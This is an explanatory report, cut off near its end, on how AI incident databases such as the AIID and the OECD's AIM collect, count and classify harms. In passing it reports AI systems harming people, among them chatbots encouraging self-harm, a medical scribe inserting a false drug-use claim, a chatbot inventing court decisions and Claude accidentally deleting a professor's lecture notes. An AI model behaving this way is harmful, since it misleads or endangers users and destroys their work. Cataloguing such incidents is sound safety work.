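# What AI incident databases show about the types of documented AI harm

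## What is an AI incident, and who keeps records of them?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system is implicated in harm, such as a death on the road, money lost to fraud, or a false statement in somebody's medical file. AI incident databases are public collections of such events, compiled largely from news reports. Few laws require anyone to report harm from AI, and those that do don't require the reports to be published. The news-based collections therefore remain the primary record of AI harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

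The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the two most used collections. In September 2026, the newest entries on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included one about an Australian patient who had let an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up, transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. In another new entry, a man in Florida allegedly used AI tools to make sexual images of a former neighbour without her consent, and then distributed them. Older examples on the database's *About* page include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person.

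The medical scribe failed at its task, and nobody intended to harm the patient. The image tools did what their user allegedly wanted, which was to cause harm. The car killed someone directly, whereas the facial recognition system caused harm only because police officers acted on its output. All four events count as incidents because an AI system played an important part in harming an identifiable person on a specific occasion.

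The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out a but-for test that the AIID's editors use to judge the system's part in a harm. They exclude an event if this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. For example, they would exclude a data breach in which a company's AI programme exposed staff data through badly set access controls, because no AI component caused it. Passing the test proves little about blame, because an event can pass even if the system was only one of several causes, the system did not malfunction, and its developer broke no law.

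### The models: aviation and computer security

The idea of a shared record of failures is much older than concern with AI. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher who founded the AIID, took it from two other fields, as he explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021).

One model was commercial aviation. Its databases combine flight data with the findings of expert investigators, so that airlines and manufacturers can learn from each other's failures. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor partly credits this continual self-examination. The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list of software security flaws that held 141,076 items when McGregor wrote. Each flaw has a number, which companies in any industry can use to be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and which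 others can use to build severity scores and research.

AI had nothing comparable. A few people kept lists of failures in Google Docs and on GitHub, but a developer who wanted to know what had gone wrong with a given type of system had to look through links. McGregor argued that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because they had no collective memory, and proposed a searchable archive in which every incident has a number, as in the CVE. For instance, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a user whom police arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

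The AIID adopted the numbering and the ambition, but it has no investigators. Its records contain what journalists, courts, companies or regulators have chosen to publish, whereas aviation records contain what experts found when they examined the aircraft and the crew's conduct. Aviation records were useful partly because they gave reliable knowledge of causes, so the aviation precedent supports keeping AI incident records more strongly than it supports expecting an 81-fold improvement from them.

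### The three main collections

McGregor started the AIID with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. The database has collected reports since 2018, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. It now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that exists to advance it, and the institute supplies engineers and other support. McGregor intended the database for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an outside study of the responses to AI harms, likewise describes it as aimed chiefly at people inside companies.

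In the AIID a report is one document, such as a news article, a court filing or a recall notice. An entry is the numbered record of one event, and it groups all the reports on that event. Entry number 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner, already held 18 reports in 2021. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry, the regulator's notice joins the existing entry and the number of incidents stays the same. (The Boeing entry also shows how generously the AIID draws its boundaries, since people still disagree about how far technology or human factors produced those crashes.)

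The other heavily used collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD convened an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*), and the monitor entered its first phase the same year. It is meant mainly to help governments learn which kinds of AI system cause harm, and the OECD also uses it to check that its definitions work on real events. The AIM uses software to scan the world's news every day, unlike the AIID, which relies on human editors. The OECD began with the press because many incidents are never disclosed publicly in any other form, but it acknowledges in its project overview, *AI Incidents*, that press coverage probably captures only a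 small subset of incidents.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of one of the private lists that McGregor had found hard to use. Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, started it in June 2019 to study the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open resource, independent of government and industry, and the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue page lists journalists, teachers and policymakers among its users. It covers controversies as well as harms, and includes algorithms that few people would call AI.

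The collections differ greatly in size:

- The AIID held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By about May 2026 it held 1,460 incidents. The highest entry number on its front page in September 2026 was 1697, but that is not a count, since editors retire a number when they merge two entries on the same event.
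- The AIM held 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards in about May 2026.
- The AIAAIC Repository held more than 700 events in August 2021, as the public-relations magazine Influence (2021) reported. beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* gives a later, undated figure of more than 1,000.

On these figures, the AIM has about six times as many incidents as the AIID, but it does not necessarily cover six times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in the United States in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches in the AIM and 12 in the AIID. Many of the AIM's matches were duplicates, or articles about a general pattern that the software had recorded as single events. After the researchers removed these, three individual cases remained in the AIM and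 six in the AIID. The search covered one narrow topic, and the ratio may well be different for others.

Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues found that some AIID entries cover one instance of a harm and others cover hundreds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether to count one incident or many when one model harms many people or the same failure recurs.

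### Three definitions

In 2021 McGregor defined an AI incident as a situation in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, harm in the real world. The AIID's current definition is looser and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This suits editors who work from other people's accounts, because they can confirm that someone has blamed an AI system in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but seldom that the blame is deserved. Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not adjudicate every factual claim. The support for an entry can range from a guilty plea in court to a single first-hand post on social media. The OECD does not independently check the news articles in its monitor either, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

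The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses "near harm" for what safety engineers usually call a near miss. Atherton and McGregor reserve the term for cases in which events were well on the way to causing harm and something outside the system stopped them. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was built into the system. The AIID files a report separately as an "issue" when nothing has happened yet. One of its examples is a news story about small changes to street signs that can fool image recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

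The OECD draws the line elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. They list four kinds:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
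- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

In the same paper, Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and they explicitly include near misses. They also grade incidents by severity. An incident is "serious" if it causes a death, and a serious incident is a "disaster" if it disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed that community or society's capacity to cope.

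The AIAAIC uses a different definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce. An incident is a sudden event that comes to public notice as a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a disruption, and that causes harm or could cause it. Requiring publicity makes sense for a project that began with reputational risk. Read strictly, the requirement of suddenness would exclude harms that build up slowly, such as years of skewed decisions by a hiring program, although the repository's coverage of controversies may include some of them.

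The definitions classify an example from the AIID's guide differently. A fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, the victim believes it and is about to transfer money, and a bank employee steps in. The AIID counts this as an incident because an outsider interrupted events that had nearly caused a loss. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard. A list that requires realised harm would exclude it, and some official schemes have this requirement. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act leaves near misses out of the "serious incidents" that companies must report. Whether the case meets the AIAAIC's definition depends on whether a foiled fraud amounts to a disruption. The table applies the definitions to this case and two others.

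| Event | AIID | AIM | List that requires realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim of a voice-cloning scam sends the money | Incident | Incident | Included |
| A bank employee stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not included |
| Researchers show that altered street signs can fool software, and nobody exploits it | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Not included |

These terms are awkward for readers who know aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life. An aviation incident is an event that only makes an accident more likely, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. The OECD's "incident" is closer to aviation's accident, and its "hazard" is closer to aviation's incident. The AIID uses "incident" for both.

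Besides near misses, the definitions differ on harm from developing an AI system. The OECD's definition includes such harm, so a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on protected works may have caused an incident before anyone has used the model. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that a story falls outside the AIID if AI is merely the destination of the data. A dispute over training data could therefore be counted in the AIM but not in the AIID, even if both had access to the same article.

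These choices affect the totals. The AIID's 1,460 incidents include near misses. If the AIM's software applies the OECD's definitions correctly, its 9,218 incidents do not, because near misses are counted among its 5,312 hazards, along with warnings about things that have not happened.

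## How does an event become an entry?

People submit documents to the AIID, and an editor decides what to do with each one. The AIM uses software to filter a daily stream of AI news, discarding nearly all of it. Because of this difference, the same event can be missing from one database and appear several times in the other.

### Submission and editing at the AIID

Anyone can submit a document through a form on the AIID's website. The submitter enters the document's web address, title, authors, date and full text, and can either name an existing entry it belongs to or propose a new one. A small group submits most of the documents. By about May 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of 40 each. The other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors.

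Correspondence between the AIID and its contributors, summarised by Mengesha and colleagues, suggests that most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles rather than searching for them. Some set up keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to find cases in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend partly on the reading habits of a little over a hundred people.

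Whether an event becomes an entry also depends on what the editors decide to research. The AIID gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election prompted Atherton to read the local coverage and then go back through earlier cases that foreign media had mostly ignored (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred in a country or involved a particular company.

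Once a submission arrives, an editor checks it against the definition. Atherton and McGregor break this check into five questions:

- Did a specific event happen, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help to produce the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source adequately support the account?

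One example is an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case in April 2026, which reportedly contained legal errors generated by AI. The filing was a specific event, and it burdened the court and the other parties. If a colleague had caught the errors in a draft, the case would normally have failed the fourth question. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline also fail it, unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

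The editor then searches the existing entries for the same names, places, systems and distinctive phrases. If the database already covers the event, the editor adds the new document to that entry as another report. If the event is new but involves the same system as an earlier incident, with similar causes and harm, the editor can record it as a "variant" of that incident. Otherwise the editor opens a new entry.

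Matching reports to entries takes judgement. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers received treatment and another that 24 went to hospital. An editor had to recognise that both described the same accident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) worked with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. They consider manual matching a bottleneck and, because it is subjective, a possible source of inconsistency. They tested programs that compare a new report with every existing entry and rank the most likely matches. Giving the programs the full text as well as the title raised their ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average, so headlines alone are often not enough. An editor would get a shortlist from the programs and make the final decision.

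Finally, the editor writes the entry: a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. Editors may use AI tools for research, but they must open the source and check every quotation, date and address. They may not guess the developer from clues such as the visual style of an image. They should give the date of the event, and use the date of the news coverage only as a last resort. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, the editors can reclassify the entry or remove it from the incident collection.

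This process can take years. In mid-2026, the AIID added an entry about a June 2021 arrest in Maryland that police allegedly based on a facial recognition lead.

### The AIM's pipeline

The AIM has used its present method since November 2024. The OECD describes the following steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that monitors the world's news, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The AIM takes only the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". This leaves about 1,000 events a day.
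2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes Event Registry's summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same two models then label each article in the event separately, using its full text, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, the event drops out.
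4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software compares the new summary with those already in the AIM and retrieves the ten most similar. The o3-mini model then judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the AIM gains an entry.

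The vote in step three protects against a single misleading article. It probably helps less when several outlets rewrite the same agency story, because they are likely to repeat the same mistake. The OECD doesn't describe any stage where a person reviews individual entries.

The AIM displays a short explanation, generated by the model, of why a label was chosen, so readers can at least check the label against the OECD's definitions. In one explanation, the model classed a warning about espionage, deepfakes and cyberattacks as a hazard, on the grounds that these harms were plausible but none had yet occurred. The explanations also suggest that the pipeline has changed since the OECD described it. In another explanation, the model rejected two labels that do not appear on the methodology page: "Complementary Information", for responses to past incidents and updates on them, and "Beneficial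 Use".

The page puts the pipeline's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The database's actual growth is closer to the higher figure, at roughly 25 a day. Its total rose from 14,530 in about May 2026 to about 19,565 in early December. Some of that growth may not be new events, since the OECD has also been relabelling entries from before November 2024 with the new method. The AIID's 148 entries in three months come to fewer than two a day.

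### Why later coverage can become a second entry

The pipeline runs daily and processes events from the previous one to four days. New articles about an event join the same entry for four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage while giving Event Registry time to group the articles. It acknowledges that articles published later are likely to become a separate event.

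Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian on a Monday. The articles that appear by Friday form one entry. If the pedestrian sues six months later, coverage of the lawsuit reaches the AIM as a new event, with a summary about a court case. Only the similarity check in step five can connect it to the accident. The check fails if the old summary is not among the ten closest, or if the model treats the lawsuit and the accident as different events. A regulator's fine the following year could add a third entry. Under the AIID's rules, the accident, lawsuit and fine all belong to one entry.

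This probably has a large effect on the AIM's totals. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, as the first reports give way to analysis and trend stories. The window also affects some harms more than others. A scam that a local paper reports once will produce one entry, whereas a death that leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a settlement may produce several.

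### What does one entry count?

Even without duplicates, entries would be a poor unit for counting harm because they vary so much in size. One of the AIID's new entries in mid-2026 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake over harmless images. Another covers Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. A third covers one resident of Indore, India, who reportedly lost about $2,000 to a caller with an AI-generated voice. The AIM has the same problem, with one entry from November 2026 covering a single law professor whose lecture notes Claude accidentally deleted.

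A single system can also produce many entries. The robotaxi company Waymo accounts for at least six of the AIID's 148 new entries. In one, a car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. In another, a car drove onto a flooded road, and in a third, a car entered light-rail tracks. A fourth entry covers several cars that drove into closed construction zones in two states. The number of Waymo entries is therefore not a count of separate faults or of separate occasions.

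Editors have no simple rule for turning events into entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Kevin Paeth and colleagues who work on the database, describes the cases they find most difficult, including failures that repeat. A translation program can produce the same sexist translation for any number of users, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom hallucinates. The AI Incident Database (AIID) proposed "variants" as a simpler way to record these repeats. But editors need to know an event's cause to decide whether it is a variant, and news reports on car crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. The AIID has separate entries for some Tesla crashes and one entry for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

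Other harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty components entered the decision process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as one entry, although an editor could reasonably treat each family as a separate incident.

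Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to divide into entries, and the AIID sometimes records both a campaign and one of its parts. It has an entry for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, that was part of a Russian campaign. Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign and one of its parts if each is well documented and useful to find on its own, but they tell editors not to open an entry for every post or image. This makes sense for an archive that people search for examples, but anyone who adds up the entries may count some harms twice.

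Some harms may not be visible in any individual. The AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any particular viewer was directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society. They include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

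Some entries are composite narratives, articles about a general pattern that a database records as one event. In July 2026, for instance, the AIM based a single entry on a report about AI-driven cyberattacks on India's financial sector. The OECD's definition may contribute to this because it covers a "series of events" as well as a single one. Human editing does not eliminate composite narratives. The chatbot search by Mengesha and colleagues found three in the AIID, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying specific cases should be filed as an issue.

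### Breadth and speed against clean counts

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough attempt to combine the collections, gives some idea of how useful the AIM's breadth is. It pooled the records of the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the AIM as they stood in early September 2026. A language model checked the summary of each AIM record that had no counterpart in the other two collections, and dropped the record unless harm had actually occurred and AI had played a part. The study then grouped records with similar wording that were dated within 45 days of each other, and used a model to sort each group into separate incidents.

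The final count was 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the AIM. So the AIM seems to record many harms that human editors have missed, even after hazards and many duplicates are removed. But the chatbot search showed that it does not do better on every subject.

The figure of 6,129 is probably somewhat too high, because Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records apart when in doubt. This is reasonable for a dataset that others will search and correct, since a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge erases an incident. *RiskNet* (2026), which describes another dataset built automatically from news, reports a similarly conservative approach and notes that a small number of events may remain split across several records.

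The AIM can also record an event within days, without waiting for a volunteer to notice it, but only if an article about the event passes Event Registry's tag filter. The AIID is slower and smaller, but its editors read the sources, attach later developments to the right entry and can correct what they wrote. The AIM generates an entry's summary and details when it adds the entry, so they may not reflect facts that emerge later.

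The AIID is also easier for outsiders to check. It publishes complete copies of its data, whereas Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time from the AIM and had to combine the files. A researcher who disagrees with the AIID's editors about what counts as one incident can regroup the entries and recount the incidents.

Editing cannot remove all uncertainty from an entry. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that outsiders cannot obtain, such as the configuration of a company's system, and facts that nobody can obtain, for example because the system kept no adequate logs. They put causation in the second group, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Even a law that required companies to report incidents would leave gaps of the second kind.

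Later analyses keep the unit that the editors choose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares the main databases, notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AIID's existing entries. The tracker uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. Its percentages are therefore percentages of entries, and in a simple count by category, the entry for the 8,000 banned Discord users counts the same as the entry for the one person in Indore who lost $2,000.

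## How do the databases classify harm?

The categories in such counts come from taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories with rules for assigning incidents to them. Some taxonomies classify incidents by the harm that occurred, which may matter most to a regulator, and others by its cause, which an engineer needs to know. Harm and cause can vary independently. A pedestrian's death is a physical harm whether the car's software failed to recognise her or the safety driver was watching a video, and the same software flaw can kill one person and only delay another.

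Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents three court decisions, which the lawyer cites in a brief without checking that they exist. The opposing lawyers bill their client for the hours they spend searching for the decisions, and the judge fines the lawyer who filed the brief. Most people who follow AI would call this a hallucination, meaning false content that a generative model presents as fact. But taxonomies often have no separate category for hallucination, so the label depends on the taxonomy and sometimes on the person applying it.

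### What harm occurred?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a harm taxonomy with fairly strict rules. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed its framework from a year of work on about 100 AIID incidents. They count something as AI harm only if it has four elements:

- an entity that experienced the harm, which can be a person, an organisation, a place or a thing;
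- a harm event, or a "harm issue" in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have;
- a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system;
- a system that qualifies as AI.

In 2017, for example, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. CSET doesn't count this as AI harm because the crash had no direct link to the train's AI. In another case, a formula for estimating kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades. CSET doesn't count this either, because its definition of AI excludes simple statistical and rule-based formulas.

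Hoffmann and Frase then divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so others can observe and verify it. It includes injury and death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm is not directly observable, although its effects may be. The suggested categories are harmful content, biased treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasions of privacy. One incident can involve both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families' debts were a tangible harm, while the algorithm's disproportionate flagging of immigrant families as suspicious was an intangible one.

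The division matters because people agree more about tangible harm. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one AIID entry, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would see only an inconvenience to viewers, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

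For the AIID, CSET uses a narrower version of the scheme. It has three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, worse treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Privacy violations and psychological harm have no categories of their own, although Hoffmann and Frase consider both relevant. Annotators record whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred, or was a more remote possibility. They don't do this for intangible harm because the reports seldom contain enough detail.

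In the lawyer's case, the fine and the wasted legal fees are financial losses, so CSET's annotators would record tangible harm. The lawyer could have prevented the losses by checking the citations, but they still count because they wouldn't have happened if the chatbot hadn't invented court decisions. The invented decisions would probably also count as detrimental content, which is an intangible harm. If the lawyer had withdrawn the brief before anyone lost money, only the intangible harm would remain.

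According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their work. Many of the incidents do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The charts contain 268 sector labels, such as "law enforcement", for all the annotated incidents and 174 for those that meet the definition. These figures suggest that roughly a third do not meet it, although some incidents may have more than one sector label.

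After classifying an event as an incident under the OECD's definition, the AIM uses software to assign it a harm type. The paper by Perset and Aranda that contains the definition also lists seven types of harm, which beSpacific reproduces: physical, psychological, reputational, environmental, and economic or financial harm, harm to the public interest, and harm to human and fundamental rights. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, including the type and severity of harm as two separate items.

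The lawyer's case clearly involves economic harm. It probably also involves reputational harm to the lawyer and some harm to the public interest, since courts depend on honest citations. But the case fits this list better than it fits the OECD's definition of an incident, which mentions property, communities and breaches of laws that protect certain rights, but not lost fees or a misled court specifically. A model that applied the definition narrowly might reject the case before assigning any harm type.

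The OECD sometimes groups the AIM's reports by news topic. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. One theme can include very different harms, since a cyberattack might cost a bank money or delay treatment at a hospital.

The AIAAIC's scheme is the most detailed. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These types include 69 specific harms, from loss of life to electronic waste. More than 25 volunteers helped develop the scheme, which they wanted the general public to understand. They tested it by making over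 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, and revised definitions where annotators disagreed.

An annotator can attach any number of these harms to an incident and marks each one as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The lawyer's brief could receive at least four labels:

- "financial/earnings loss", for the fees and the fine;
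- "information degradation", whose definition expressly includes "hallucinatory" information;
- "over-reliance", meaning excessive belief in a system's accuracy;
- "loss of right to due process", as a potential harm, if the brief might have damaged the client's case.

These labels belong to four different types of harm, so a chart of harms by type would count the brief four times. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to leave causes out of the scheme but did not entirely succeed. For example, the lawyer's over-reliance on the chatbot is better described as the cause of the harm than as a harm.

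### Why did it happen?

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the technical causes of incidents, which news reports seldom explain. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor set out three linked lists. The lists cover AI systems' goals (such as translation or face recognition), methods (such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) and technical failures (such as biased training data).

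An annotator starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports, and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The annotator then uses these incidents, along with expert knowledge of how such systems work, to infer the method and then the likely failure. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a man arrested by police after Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them". The goal was translation, and similar incidents included Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". Experts know that translation models often have too little training text in less common languages and dialects, so "limited training data" and "distributional bias" were plausible failures.

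The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable, and attaches the passage that supports it. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12% of the database, roughly half of the labels were only "potential". A wrong label on one translation failure may also lead the annotator to mislabel the next.

For the lawyer's case, the goal would be "chatbot" and the method "transformer". The likely failure is "misinformation generation hazard", one of the most common failure labels on the AI Incident Database's GMF page. GMF covers only technical causes, so it leaves out the lawyer's failure to check the citations. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to build a better chatbot, but a law firm would learn little from it about avoiding the same mistake.

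The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers gathered from many published sources, also has a causal taxonomy. It is much less technical than GMF and makes room for human causes. The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT taxonomies defines three variables:

- Entity is the main cause of the harm: AI, human or other.
- Intent is "intentional" if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, "unintentional" if it was unexpected, and "other" if this is unclear.
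- Timing is before deployment, after deployment or other.

The lawyer's case is clearly unintentional and happened after deployment, but the entity is harder to choose. The definition of "AI" includes systems that generate harmful content, and the definition of "human" includes people who use AI improperly. Both definitions fit the case, so two careful annotators could choose different entities without either making a mistake.

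The labels "AI" and "intentional" don't imply, even together, that an AI system meant to do harm. Listing "AI" as the entity doesn't mean that the system acted on its own initiative, and the definition of "intentional" includes an AI system that somebody programmed to deceive. At least 127 of the incidents on the AIID's page must carry both labels, because intentional incidents outnumber those attributed to humans and "other" causes by that much.

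### The seven MIT domains

The labels that appear most often in charts of AI incidents come from another part of the MIT repository, its domain taxonomy. It has seven domains:

| Domain | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of a group, worse performance for some groups, hateful or violent content |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
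| 3. Misinformation | False information that a system generates inadvertently, loss of a shared view of reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, weapons |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Excessive trust in AI, loss of human control over decisions |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Worse jobs, concentration of power, energy use |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable performance, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones |

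The AIID's page divides the domains into 23 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues count 24, probably because the repository has added one since the AIID copied the list.

Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a taxonomy of harms. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes it as a taxonomy of risks and points out that it has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. The definitions support Mylius, since domain 4 depends on somebody's purpose and domain 7 on how a system failed, although discrimination in domain 1 is closer to a harm. A robotaxi killing a cyclist and another stopping on a tram line would probably both fall under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", so the domain label alone would not show that somebody had died.

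The lawyer's brief could fit at least three subdomains. Subdomain 3.1, "false or misleading information", covers systems that inadvertently generate incorrect information and give their users false beliefs. Subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust AI systems too much. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that don't perform reliably, especially in critical applications. If the lawyer had known that the decisions were invented and hoped that nobody would check, the case would instead belong in subdomain 4.3, which covers fraud and cheating.

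### Where do hallucinations go?

The table shows plausible labels for the lawyer's brief, on the assumption that the lawyer believed the citations were real.

| Taxonomy | Plausible labels |
|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible: financial loss. Intangible: detrimental content |
| OECD harm types | Economic or financial, reputational, public interest |
| AIAAIC | Financial loss, information degradation, over-reliance, potential loss of due process |
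| GMF | Chatbot, transformer, misinformation generation hazard |
| MIT causal | AI or human, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain | Misinformation (3.1), overreliance (5.1) or lack of capability (7.3) |

None of these labels is "hallucination", which makes it hard to count hallucinations with the MIT domains. The cases may be spread over several subdomains, each of which also contains other kinds of incidents. Subdomain 7.3, for example, includes self-driving cars that misjudge the road. Searching the reports for words such as "fabricated" or "nonexistent" and checking the results by hand would probably work better than relying on any single category.

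The name "misinformation" can also confuse readers. In the MIT taxonomy, this category (domain 3) mostly covers falsehoods that nobody intended, including those that mislead only one user. In everyday use, the word suggests false stories spread among the public, often deliberately, but the taxonomy puts deliberate disinformation campaigns in domain 4 with other forms of misuse. A small misinformation segment in a chart therefore doesn't show that either AI-generated propaganda or hallucinations are rare.

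The same ambiguity affects the medical scribe that reportedly added psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's records. It produced false information, which suggests subdomain 3.1, but it also failed to transcribe accurately, which suggests 7.3. A classifier that consistently applies one of these labels can move a whole group of incidents from one domain to the other.

### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

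Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker's classification tool, gave two reasons for using a language model to classify incidents. The number of incident reports could far exceed what human annotators can handle, and a model can apply a new taxonomy to old incidents without anyone rereading them.

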